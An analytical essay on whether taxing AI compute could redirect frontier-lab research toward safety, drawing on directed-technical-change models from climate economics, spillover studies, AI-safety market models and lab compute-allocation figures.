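# Whether taxing compute can redirect AI research toward safety

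## What a compute levy is and what would count as redirection

A compute levy is a tax or fee based on the computing power that a company buys, owns or uses for artificial intelligence (AI). A government could charge it on sales of AI chips, for example, or on each hour that a chip runs. Most current proposals aim to raise revenue or protect jobs. Many researchers also worry that AI models gain abilities faster than their developers learn to prevent serious harm. Taxing compute, a main input to those gains, could in principle shift research from making models more powerful to making them safer. It could also slow both kinds of research without moving effort from one to the other. Nobody has yet observed a compute levy changing the direction of research, so a judgement has to rest on economic models, experience with other taxes and controls, and how AI companies use their compute now.

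### Compute and its three uses

In AI, "compute" means processing power, which covers both the specialised chips that carry out a model's calculations and the time they run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which need skilled people to put them to work. Developing a model takes compute because the model learns by passing large amounts of data through an enormous number of calculations. Deploying it also takes compute because chips have to calculate every answer to a user.

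Sastry and colleagues point out that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. A regulator can detect large clusters of chips, count the chips and keep them from particular users, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. This is why people who want to influence AI development think of taxing compute. But a regulator who has counted a company's chips still does not know what kind of research runs on them.

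*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a regulator should split the compute of a frontier laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It distinguishes three uses of that compute. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and looks for better ways to train them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause serious harm, and includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing a model for dangerous behaviour). All three compete for the same chips. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

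### Uniform levies, targeted levies and the "safety tax"

A uniform levy charges the same rate whatever the compute is used for. A targeted levy applies only to compute used for capability research, so someone has to distinguish that research from safety research.

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the British economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm their activity does to others. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke will keep producing until one more unit is worth only what it costs the factory to make, regardless of the harm to its neighbours. A tax equal to the harm from one more unit makes that harm part of the factory's costs, so it produces less.

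The harm from AI depends on how compute is used. An hour of chip time can raise risk if it trains a more dangerous model, or lower risk if it finds the faults in that model. A uniform levy taxes both uses equally. By Pigou's reasoning, it overtaxes safety research, which has a better claim to a subsidy than to a tax. A targeted levy follows that reasoning more closely but requires telling the two uses apart.

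In the AI literature, a "safety tax" is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe, not a government tax. If a chatbot checks each answer for dangerous content before sending it, the delay and extra expense are the safety tax. The term is easy to confuse with a tax on compute, partly because a 2023 paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, which Gan cites among models of AI races, has "compute pricing" and "the safety tax" side by side in its title. A levy can increase the safety tax, because safety checks and safety research also use compute.

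### Three outcomes of the same levy

Suppose a laboratory does 90 units of capability research and 10 units of safety research a month, where a unit is a fixed amount of work. After a levy takes effect, capability research falls to 72 units. Whether the levy has redirected research depends on what happens to safety research.

| | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
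| Before the levy | 90 | 10 | 10.0% | |
| After, case A | 72 | 8 | 10.0% | Slower, same direction |
| After, case B | 72 | 10 | 12.2% | Higher share, no more safety work |
| After, case C | 72 | 18 | 20.0% | Redirection |

Case A can happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose that compute is the only cost of research, that the levy raises its price by 25 percent, and that the laboratory keeps both budgets the same in dollars. Each budget now buys 80 percent as much as before, or 72 units and 8. Safety spending would be unchanged, but the laboratory would do a fifth less safety work, so the test has to count work rather than spending.

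In case B the laboratory shields its safety research from the levy. The safety share rises from 10 percent to 12.2 percent (10 units out of 82), and a regulator who watched only the share would report a success, although the laboratory is doing no more safety research than before. Any gain comes from slower capability research, which may be worth having but is a separate aim from redirection. Sastry and colleagues list "differentially advancing beneficial AI development" and changing the overall pace of AI progress as separate uses of compute policy.

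Only case C is redirection, because safety research itself rises. The extra 8 units need not come from capability research. A laboratory could take them from the compute that serves its customers and keep capability research at 90.

The levy's effect has to be measured against the same month in a world without it, because compute grows so fast that a before-and-after comparison misleads. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, the company's bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion in April to June 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same months of 2026, which amounts to doubling about every six months. If research grew at that rate, the invented laboratory would go from 90 and 10 units to 180 and 20 in half a year without the levy. If the levy held it to 144 and 16, its safety research would have grown by 60 percent but would still be a fifth smaller than without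 the levy.

Labels can mislead as well. A laboratory that had really cut capability research from 90 units to 80 and kept safety research at 10 could reclassify 8 of the capability units as safety and report 72 and 18. It could do this honestly. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, so a good deal of work could go under either heading. A fair test would need a rule for classifying such work, set before the levy starts and followed by the laboratory afterwards.

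### Safety knowledge relative to capability

The table's three columns of figures all describe research done in a month. A fourth measure is how much safety knowledge exists by the time a model reaches a given level of capability. A levy can increase this without redirecting any research, because slower capability research leaves more months for safety research before a model reaches that level.

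Suppose that in the invented laboratory the next dangerous ability takes 900 units of capability research, and each unit of safety research adds one unit of knowledge. Without the levy, the ability arrives after 10 months, when the laboratory has 100 units of safety knowledge. With the levy, the laboratory does 72 units of capability research a month, so the ability arrives after 12.5 months. By then the laboratory has 100 units of safety knowledge in case A, 125 in case B and 225 in case C. The total in case A is the same as without the levy because both kinds of research slow in the same proportion. In case B it is a quarter higher, although monthly safety work has not changed, because the laboratory has more time.

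That last result holds only if all safety knowledge comes from dedicated research. Gan assumes that half of it, at the starting allocation, needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory also learns from studying the models it has already released. If this is applied to case A, and the other half of the learning falls in proportion to safety research, the laboratory gains 9 units of knowledge a month and reaches the dangerous ability with 112.5 units instead of 100. So slowing alone can improve the fourth measure even where safety research shrinks, if enough of the learning depends on time rather than compute.

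More knowledge at each level of capability does not guarantee less danger. Gan separates the risk of each step up in capability from the risk that accumulates each month a model of a given ability exists. Slower progress prolongs the second kind of exposure, and if safety work teaches little, the extra exposure outweighs the extra knowledge. The stock of knowledge is also very hard to observe. Gan measures it by the proportion by which it lowers later risk, which no one can work out by counting papers or tests. The measure helps in thinking about what a slowdown is worth, but an auditor could not yet use it.

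### How laboratories divide compute now

The fullest figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which in October 2026 published its prospectus for a public share sale. Its chips, data centres and power cost $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion they cost in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that, or at most 27 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so at least 73 percent went to other uses.

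Those other uses go beyond research to include free use of Claude and Anthropic's internal use of it. Tom's Hardware estimates free use at no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and internal use together. Alongside the filing, Gan reports independent estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

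| Laboratory and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 56% | everything except paying customers | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers | Gan, from the filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers | Gan, from the filing |
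| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and development | Epoch AI, in Gan |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research and development | Epoch AI, in Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and development | Epoch AI, in Gan |

The filing and the outside estimate roughly agree for Anthropic in 2025, given that the filing's figure covers more. The two laboratories seem to have moved in opposite directions since then, but the periods and definitions differ too much to be confident of this. All of these figures are shares of spending, not chip time. Based on them, a levy on all compute would fall mainly on research at Anthropic and about equally on research and other uses at OpenAI. Anthropic's split is partly a choice. It told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it could have sold more of the compute it used for research.

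None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. The filing does not provide the split, and Anthropic says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The one measurement of safety compute comes from Anthropic's September 2026 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that the public should be able to follow how laboratories allocate compute. About 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

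The 6 percent figure is a weak basis for a baseline. It covers a single week, which *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives as 13 to 20 July, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. It may also be too low, because Anthropic classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work when it counted compute. Press reports give a second figure of 12 percent but disagree about what it measures. Soni describes it as the safety share of the research that AI carries out itself, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute used by such AI-driven work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures of this kind. A series of these measurements with consistent labels would be the first real way to see whether a levy had changed anything.

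There appears to be no public figure for safety compute at the other large developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The closest is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Because the pledge covers a fixed amount of compute, it becomes a much smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company buys more chips. It also does not show how much compute OpenAI later used for this work.

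Counting publications does not fill the gap. The essay *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to compare laboratories by what they publish, but its author conceded that the method counts every output equally, even though blog posts can represent very different amounts of work. A commenter on the essay raised the harder problem that laboratories rarely publish the research that improves their best models, which hides capability work and makes the safety share look too high. At Google DeepMind, a large output of other science lowers the published safety share, so there is no simple correction.

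If Anthropic's week in July was typical, about 94 percent of its research compute goes to capabilities and 6 percent to safety, a smaller safety share than in the hypothetical laboratory. Research is roughly two thirds of all compute spending, so safety would get about 4 percent of the total. Because that share is so small, moving about 6 percent of capability compute to safety would double safety's compute, and Anthropic could do this today without a levy.

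## Working out why research follows the field that is ahead

A laboratory that could already double the compute it uses for safety research, but doesn't, presumably expects to gain more by using that compute for capability research. Predicting whether a tax would change its decision requires explaining why one field of research is more profitable than another. Economists study how prices, market size and existing knowledge steer research between fields, which they call directed technical change. The idea goes back to John Hicks, a British economist who suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

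The version most relevant to taxes comes from climate economics. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues asked what it would take to move research from fossil fuels to clean energy. In their model, a temporary push can permanently redirect research, but only under certain conditions. The two fields discussed below are clean and dirty energy. Whether capability and safety research behave the same way is a separate question.

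### Two inputs and a fixed number of scientists

The model economy makes one final product from two inputs, a clean one and a dirty one. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily users replace one with the other. If the price of the clean input rises by 1 percent relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty input that users buy falls by about ε percent. The inputs are substitutes, like solar and coal power, when ε is above 1, and complements, meaning users need both, when it is below 1.

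In each sector, workers make one input with machines that only that sector uses. Machines have a weight of α in production, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third, roughly capital's share of income. The average quality of a sector's machines, A_c for clean and A_d for dirty, represents everything that past research in the field has achieved.

At the start of each period, every scientist chooses a sector and is then randomly assigned a machine in it. She succeeds in improving the machine with probability η. Success raises the machine's quality by a fixed percentage and earns her the monopoly profit on it for one period. Because the gain is a percentage of existing quality, a success is worth more in a field that is already more advanced.

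The model makes two assumptions that matter later: knowledge from one sector does not help the other, and the number of scientists never changes. Under the second assumption, every scientist who leaves dirty research takes up clean research, so the model cannot represent a tax that merely slows research as a whole. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) warn that this assumption is not harmless in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review that one of the model's creators co-wrote.

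### Three influences on profit

A scientist goes where she expects the higher profit. Acemoglu and colleagues write the profit of clean research relative to dirty research as a product:

Relative profit = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

The first term compares the chances of success, and drops out if they are equal, as they are in the paper's simulations. The other three are the effects of price (p), market size (L, the number of workers in each sector) and existing knowledge (A).

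Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, which is a dirty lead of 2, and ε is 3. The lead is made up, but the formulas come from the paper.

The price effect favours the clean field. Workers can change sectors, so both sectors have to pay the same wage, and the clean sector, which has worse machines, can do this only if its input sells for more. The price ratio is (A_c/A_d)^−(1−α), which makes the clean input 1.59 times as expensive as the dirty one. A higher input price makes it worth buying more machines, and this demand rises more than in proportion to the price. Raising 1.59 to the power 1.5 gives a price effect of 2.

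Market size, by contrast, favors the dirty field. The clean input costs 59 percent more, so users buy only a quarter as much of it as of the dirty input. The clean sector therefore employs 40 workers for every 100 in the dirty sector. Demand for machines rises and falls with the number of workers using them, so the market-size effect is 0.40. Existing knowledge also favors the dirty field, because a scientist in the clean field improves a machine that is only half as good, which makes the knowledge effect 0.5.

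Multiplying 2 by 0.40 by 0.5 gives 0.40, so clean research earns 40 percent of what dirty research earns. The price advantage and the knowledge handicap cancel. They do so for any lead and any ε, as long as one ignores the improvements that scientists make during the current period, and only the market-size effect remains:

Relative profit ≈ (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

If ε is above 1, the exponent is positive and the field that is behind earns less. If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative and that field earns more.

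| Part of relative profit, dirty lead of 2 | Formula | ε = 3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | (A_c/A_d)^−1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Market size | (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)) | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Existing knowledge | A_c/A_d | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | | 0.40 | 1.26 |

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous give a shorter explanation. Profits from research are proportional to a sector's revenue, so scientists go to the sector with more revenue. With ε at 3, the clean sector charges 1.59 times the dirty sector's price and sells a quarter as much, so its revenue is 40 percent of the dirty sector's. With ε at 0.5, users cannot easily do without the clean input, so at the same higher price they buy 79 percent as much of it as of the dirty input. The clean sector then takes in 26 percent more revenue than the dirty one and attracts the scientists.

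When the inputs are substitutes and dirty technology starts far enough ahead, every scientist chooses dirty research. Clean technology then stops improving, so the gap grows and dirty research becomes even more attractive in the next period. Later work on patents has also found evidence of this path dependence. In the model, dirty production keeps growing until it destroys the environment's capacity to recover, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster.

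### Adding a tax and a subsidy

A government can change the scientists' choice by taxing the dirty input at a rate τ, or by subsidising the profits from clean research at a rate q. The subsidy multiplies the relative profit of clean research by (1+q). A tax on the profits of dirty research could have the same effect, since scientists who leave one field can only move to the other.

The tax on the dirty input works through its buyers. It does not change the relative price that the two sectors receive, because workers still have to earn the same in both. But buyers now pay (1+τ) times as much for the dirty input, so they buy more of the clean one, relative to the dirty one, by a factor of (1+τ)^ε. Workers and machine sales follow. With both policies in place,

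Relative profit ≈ (1+q) × (1+τ)^ε × (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

The appendix to the 2012 paper and the 2022 review both give these two policy factors.

In the example, clean research earns 40 percent of what dirty research earns, so its relative earnings must rise by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, for the two to match. A subsidy alone would have to be 152 percent. A tax needs to be only 36 percent, because with ε at 3 its effect is cubed, and 1.36³ is about 2.5. The tax raises clean sales from 25 to 63 percent of dirty sales. Clean sales then bring in the same revenue as dirty sales, because their price is 1.59 times as high.

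Counting the current period's improvements changes these figures a little. Acemoglu and colleagues use five-year periods in which a field gains about 10 percent if all scientists work in it. To be sure of moving everyone, the subsidy then has to be 160 percent, or the tax just over 37 percent. Between about 144 and 160 percent, the subsidy could succeed or fail, because the clean market grows enough to justify moving only if the other scientists move too. A government offering a subsidy in this range would also have to convince scientists that the others will move.

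The size of the lead matters a lot. The next table applies the paper's formulas to three hypothetical leads, with ε = 3 and the same five-year periods.

| Dirty lead | Boost needed | Tax alone | Subsidy alone | Periods until the policy can stop | Periods to match one period of dirty growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 times | 36% | 152% | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6.3 times | 85% | 535% | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 21.5 times | 178% | 2,054% | 25 | 11 |

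The tax and subsidy rates are those needed at the start, and both fall as clean technology catches up.

Whether easier substitution makes a tax more powerful depends on what is held fixed. If the lead is held at 2, raising ε from 3 to 10 increases the tax needed from 36 to 52 percent, because users abandon the worse input almost completely. If the clean sector's revenue is instead held at 40 percent of the dirty sector's, the same increase in ε lowers the tax needed to 10 percent, because that revenue ratio now implies a smaller lead. The second case applies to Acemoglu and colleagues, who fit their simulations to actual energy production. Their most optimistic results, at ε of 10, therefore start from a smaller technological gap than their results at ε of 3.

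### What delay costs

The last column of the table shows the paper's measure of the short-run cost of intervention. It is the number of periods the economy needs, after research switches from dirty to clean, to reach the output that one more period of dirty research would have brought. Growth is slow at first because scientists are improving the input that the economy uses less. Reaching that output takes three periods with a lead of 2 and eleven with a lead of 10.

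Waiting makes the switch to clean research harder. Without a policy, the dirty lead grows by about 10 percent a period, so a lead of 2 becomes 2.42 after ten years. The tax needed rises from 36 to 48 percent and the subsidy from 152 to 225 percent, and clean research needs support for ten periods instead of eight. In the older climate models, policy cannot affect how fast technology improves, so delay brings more pollution but does not make the later switch harder.

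The gap between the two fields widens with every year of delay, but the case for acting quickly depends largely on how much weight one gives the distant future. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the welfare loss from delay as a permanent percentage cut in consumption. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, which gives future generations nearly the same weight as the present one, a ten-year delay causes a loss of 8.5 percent with ε at 10 and 2.3 percent with ε at 3. At 1.5 percent a year, the losses are 0.69 and 0.04 percent. The last figure is so small because, with that discount rate and ε at 3, research doesn't move to the clean field for about 50 years even under the best policy.

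### When the intervention can stop

Once clean technology is slightly ahead, the market-size effect that held it back starts to favour it, and scientists choose clean research without a subsidy. If dirty technology starts with a lead of 2, clean technology takes eight periods, or 40 years, to reach this point, after which the government can stop intervening.

An ε above 1 is enough to keep research in the clean field, but the damage stops only if dirty production also stops growing. That requires ε to be at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 when α is one third. Between 1 and 1.5, better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, which raises demand for the dirty input too. If ε were 1.25 and clean quality improved by 2 percent a year, dirty production would still grow by about 0.3 percent a year, even with no dirty research. In that case, the research subsidy could end, but the tax on the dirty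 input would have to be permanent.

| ε, with α at one third | Research without a policy | Effect of a temporary push |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | goes to the lagging field, then to both | none that lasts |
| 1 to 1.5 | goes to the leading field | redirects research for good, but dirty production keeps growing |
| Above 1.5 | goes to the leading field | redirects research for good, and dirty production dies away |

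The environment fares worst when clean and dirty inputs are complements, even though clean research then needs no help to catch up. Scientists work in the clean field until it catches up with the dirty one, then divide between the two, in equal numbers if the chances of success are equal. A temporary subsidy does not change that division in the long run. The economy cannot grow without more of both inputs, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only an end to growth would prevent disaster.

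They also consider a variant in which research either makes existing machines more productive or makes them pollute less. Clean research then improves the dirty technology and depends on it, so it does not produce a rival that could take over the market. Subsidies can still redirect research and prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they lower long-run growth because they take scientists away from improving productivity. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous reach a similar result for what they call grey innovation, such as a more efficient petrol engine. A temporary push can therefore work only if the favoured technology can eventually replace the other one.

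Even a temporary policy can outlast the people who introduce it. In the simulation with ε at 3 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the carbon tax keeps rising for more than 185 years. Hart (2019), in *To Everything There Is a Season*, disputes that the tax would ever end. In his model, which is closer to the standard climate models, research subsidies start high and then decline, while emissions taxes keep rising without limit.

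### Why a tax and a subsidy together

On its own, a tax on the dirty input can redirect research and, in the 2012 model, avert disaster. The 2012 paper still recommends combining the tax with a research subsidy, because the market fails in two ways. Producers of the dirty input do not pay for the damage they cause, and scientists earn nothing from later research that builds on theirs.

The second failure affects the direction of research only because it is larger for clean research than for dirty research, a difference that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain. If the economy is going to move to clean energy, the market for dirty technology will shrink, so most of the benefit of a better gas turbine comes soon, while its inventor can still profit from it. Much of the benefit of a better solar panel comes later, through even better panels that other people will invent. A market based only on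 near-term profit therefore undervalues clean research more than dirty research, even after a tax has put the right price on pollution.

Using the tax to correct both failures means setting it higher than the pollution justifies. Suppose the damage in the example with a lead of 2 warrants a 10 percent tax. That tax boosts clean research by a factor of 1.33, and an 89 percent subsidy provides the rest of the boost needed. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be 36 percent, and people would give up some dirty production that was worth more than the harm it did.

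Acemoglu and colleagues find that with ε at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, a tax used alone has to start 40 times higher than a tax combined with a subsidy. This ratio overstates the disadvantage of using a tax alone, because the tax in the combined policy is very low. The welfare loss from using a tax alone is a more informative measure. They estimate it at 1.0 to 1.7 percent of consumption with ε at 10, and 1.9 to 3.2 percent with ε at 3. That loss is real, but it is hardly a reason to reject a tax where a subsidy is impossible.

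Hart puts more weight on the tax. In his main case, a regulator who can tax but not subsidise obtains 91 percent of the possible benefits, while one who can subsidise but not tax obtains only 36 percent. These figures cover all the benefits of climate policy, including those from burning less fuel today, so they do not show that a tax is the better way to redirect researchers.

### What longer patents change

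In the 2012 model that supports the subsidy, a patent lasts for one period, or five years, so a scientist has no reason to care what the carbon tax will be in ten years. Greaker and Heggedal (2012) object to this assumption in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change*. They let inventors keep their profits until someone produces a better machine, so expected future taxes affect what scientists choose to research today. A moderate tax that everyone expects to rise can then draw scientists into clean research at once, and in their simulation with ε at 10, the subsidy is unnecessary in every period.

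If ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy, is 3, they still find a temporary subsidy necessary, because fitting the model to actual energy production then gives dirty technology a much larger lead. They think 10 is more likely, because an electric car does nearly everything a petrol car does. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous collect estimates that point lower. Two studies put the elasticity at 2 to 3, but two others find values above 3 for electricity generation. On these figures, the subsidy still has a role in much of the economy.

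Dechezleprêtre and Hémous also reply that markets would undervalue the field with the longer future even if patents lasted forever and later inventors had to compensate earlier ones for lost profits. An inventor would still earn only on the quality she had reached herself, not on the better machines that others built from it. When the two fields are complements, this bias mostly disappears because both keep growing side by side, and a tax on the damage can then provide most of the correction needed.

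The critics later moved closer to the original position. In *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change*, Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl (2018) kept forward-looking scientists and added diminishing returns, so that each extra scientist in a field achieves less. They conclude that governments should give priority to clean research. When most scientists work on clean technology, more of them build on one another's results and each faces a greater risk that a rival will replace her invention, so the private reward for clean research falls further short of its social value.

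Of the points in the 2012 comment, only the one about credibility still holds. An expected tax can redirect research before anyone pays it, but only if scientists and their employers believe the tax will be introduced and will last.

### Knowledge that passes between fields

A more serious challenge is to the assumption that researchers build only on work in their own field. Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries, and the inventors of the modern solar cell used what semiconductor researchers already knew about silicon. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, uses both examples to argue that a lagging field does not have to start from scratch. The other field's lead is less of an obstacle if researchers in the lagging field can borrow from its work.

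A formula in the review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous gives a rough estimate of how much spillovers between fields weaken path dependence. If a scientist's progress depends equally on the knowledge in both fields, then in the example with ε at 3 and a dirty lead of 2, clean research needs a boost of 1.26 times instead of 2.5, and a tax of about 8 percent is enough, instead of 36 percent. Path dependence is much weaker but still present. Under the same assumption, it disappears if ε is below 2.5, the middle of the 2-to-3 range from the estimates above. So if spillovers are this strong, it is uncertain whether energy research locks in at all.

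Acemoglu and colleagues note that their main results hold even with some spillovers, provided that clean research can advance on its own knowledge once it is far enough ahead. A later model by Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr (2016) allows occasional radical inventions to build on whichever technology is better. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous write that this reduces path dependence without removing it, and that the best policy still combines a carbon tax with large subsidies for clean research.

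Donald uses citations between American patents to estimate how much knowledge spills over. He finds the spillovers large enough to prevent lock-in in both transport and electricity generation. Without spillovers, his model predicts that dirty technology would have become more entrenched in the 2010s, whereas clean technology gained ground. Citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom, but this mismatch still counts against the simplest version of the 2012 model.

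Without spillovers, the best policy in Donald's model is a big push, with subsidies for clean research that start at 348 percent (transport) and 210 percent (electricity) of the ordinary gap between the private and social value of research. With spillovers and a proper carbon price, the subsidies average 38 and 66 percent of that gap over the first century. Small policies also have some effect with spillovers, whereas in the 2012 model a subsidy just below the threshold may not redirect any researchers.

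The change is slow even with spillovers. Donald simulates a carbon price of $51 a tonne together with a 30 percent tax credit for clean innovation. In the long run, these policies nearly double the quality of clean technology relative to dirty technology, but getting halfway there takes 83 years in transport and 97 in electricity. He finds a general trade-off between the speed of the shift and its size. When the lagging field learns easily from the leader, a policy acts quickly, but neither field can get far ahead of the other, so the final shift is small. When each field learns mostly from its own research, the final shift is large but slow. Learning by doing, in which producers improve a technology by using it, does not help, because it favours whichever technology already has the larger market.

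Spillovers also raise doubt about whether to tax the leading field's research at all. Dobkowitz (2023) points out that knowledge from outside the green sector makes later green innovation easier, and asks whether governments should tax fossil research or subsidise it. Donald's results suggest that the answer depends on what else the government taxes. If even a small and growing carbon price pushes dirty technology out of use, some dirty research can continue so that clean researchers can learn from it, and welfare is only slightly lower than under the ideal policy. Without a carbon price, cutting emissions means shutting down dirty research, which deprives clean researchers of a source of ideas, slows growth and reduces welfare far more.

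## Checking whether the model fits capability and safety research

In the climate model, clean research can be profitable because clean energy can replace dirty energy in the market. Safety research has no comparable product. A company that wants an AI model to write its software cannot buy a set of safety tests instead, however good the tests are. Whether the climate model's predictions carry over to AI depends on whether and how safety research makes money, and on how much safety and capability researchers learn from each other's work.

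### Safety as a rival product

Safety research would resemble solar power only if it produced a different kind of AI system that did the same jobs with less danger. For example, a system whose reasoning people could fully inspect might compete with ordinary models for the same customers. If customers switched readily between the two, ε would be above 1 and the 2012 model would apply as it stands. A large enough temporary push could then move research to the safer design permanently.

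But most safety research, including alignment, interpretability and evaluation, works on a capable model and has little use without one. It is more like a filter on a factory chimney than a solar panel, so it fits the variant of the 2012 model in which clean research improves existing machines and subsidies have to be permanent. The climate model's most attractive prediction, that support can stop after some years, therefore probably fails for most current safety research.

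### Customers who need both

Safety and capability are complements if customers get little from one without the other. A travel agency gains nothing from a fluent chatbot that gives its customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of how much profit-seeking firms would spend on safety.

In the model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much safety training to pay for. The firms then bargain with the developer over access fees, and each can add its own safety training before they compete for sales. Using AI lowers a firm's production costs but adds an accident cost, which shrinks as a power of the amount of safety-training data. If that power were one half, four times as much data would halve the accident cost.

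Tsoy does not model capability research, but when the two costs are added together, the same percentage cut saves more on the larger one. Suppose a unit costs $8 to produce and accidents add another $2. A 10 percent cut saves 80 cents in production or 20 cents in accidents, so capability is the better target for research. Once better models have brought the production cost down to $1, the same cut saves 10 cents in production or 20 cents in accidents, and safety becomes the better target. Research then goes to the field that is behind, as the 2012 model predicts when ε is below 1.

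If all safety research worked this way, it would catch up without a push, and a temporary push would have no lasting effect. A tax would also have less effect, because customers who need both inputs cannot easily switch. The 36 percent tax that was enough in the earlier example, where ε was 3, would raise the lagging field's relative profit by a factor of only 1.17 if ε were 0.5.

Firms may spend too little on safety even when their customers want it. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms that use the model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. But the developer may invest too little, because it pays for the model's safety training and receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If $1 million of training were worth $1.5 million to the whole market and the developer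 could recover only half of that, it would lose $250,000.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. This omission matters because customers put much less pressure on developers to prevent harm to other people than harm to themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents involving a company's product and its customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers who have been hurt can stop buying, which adds to the pressure from lawsuits. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the victims may never have been customers, and the damages may exceed everything the developer owns.

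Research that prevents such an attack is largely a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Trout argues that the companies building the most capable models do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and their rivals can use the results. Competition for market share also draws research away from safety. A serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

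A tax on capability does little if safety research earns no profit. In the 2012 model, the tax multiplies the relative profit of safety research, which stays at zero if it starts there. A subsidy paid as a percentage of profits fails for the same reason. Redirecting research then requires either funding that doesn't depend on sales, such as grants, or a rule that makes safety a condition of selling the capable AI model.

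In practice the private return on safety research is not zero, because laboratories also do it out of conviction, for their reputation or to forestall regulation. In the week in July when Anthropic spent about 6 percent of its research compute on safety, customers may have needed only a little safety work for each unit of capability, or the company may have been providing a public good that its customers did not demand. Data over a longer period could help to distinguish these explanations. The safety share should rise as capability gets further ahead of safety if safety is mainly a complement, but should depend more on company policy and competitive pressure if it is mainly a public good.

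Insurers could turn part of this public good into something developers have to buy. They can refuse to cover a developer that fails an audit, charge less to developers that take better precautions, or pay for safety research themselves. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He doubts that such an insurer would appear without government action. He also cites insurers in other industries that underpriced risk to win business or encouraged clients to comply only superficially.

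### Rules that make release depend on safety

A government can create the same demand directly by prohibiting the release of a capable model until its developer has done enough safety work. The developer then needs both capability and safety knowledge to earn anything from the model. In the 2012 model's terms, safety research changes from a public good into a complement to capability research, with ε close to zero.

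The invented laboratory from the first section does 90 units of capability research and 10 of safety research a month, and it reaches a dangerous ability after 900 units of capability research. Suppose a rule prohibits releasing a model with that ability until the laboratory has 150 units of safety knowledge. If the laboratory keeps its current split, the model is ready after 10 months but cannot be released until month 15. If it can move effort freely between the fields, it can meet both requirements after 10.5 months by doing 85.7 units of capability research and 14.3 of safety research a month, which raises monthly safety research by 43 percent without a levy.

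If the requirement were this strict, a compute levy would slow the laboratory down but leave the proportions of capability and safety research unchanged. The 2012 model implies the same result, because a tax changes relative profit by a factor of (1+τ)^ε, which is 1 when ε is zero. A levy could still raise money or gain time, but the requirement would determine the direction of research.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard, for the developer or for the firms that use its model, raises investment in safety, but a strict standard lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak rules can reduce safety. A rule on release does not cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own use. It would also redirect research only if the official test measures something that safety research provides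 and capability research does not, which is far from certain.

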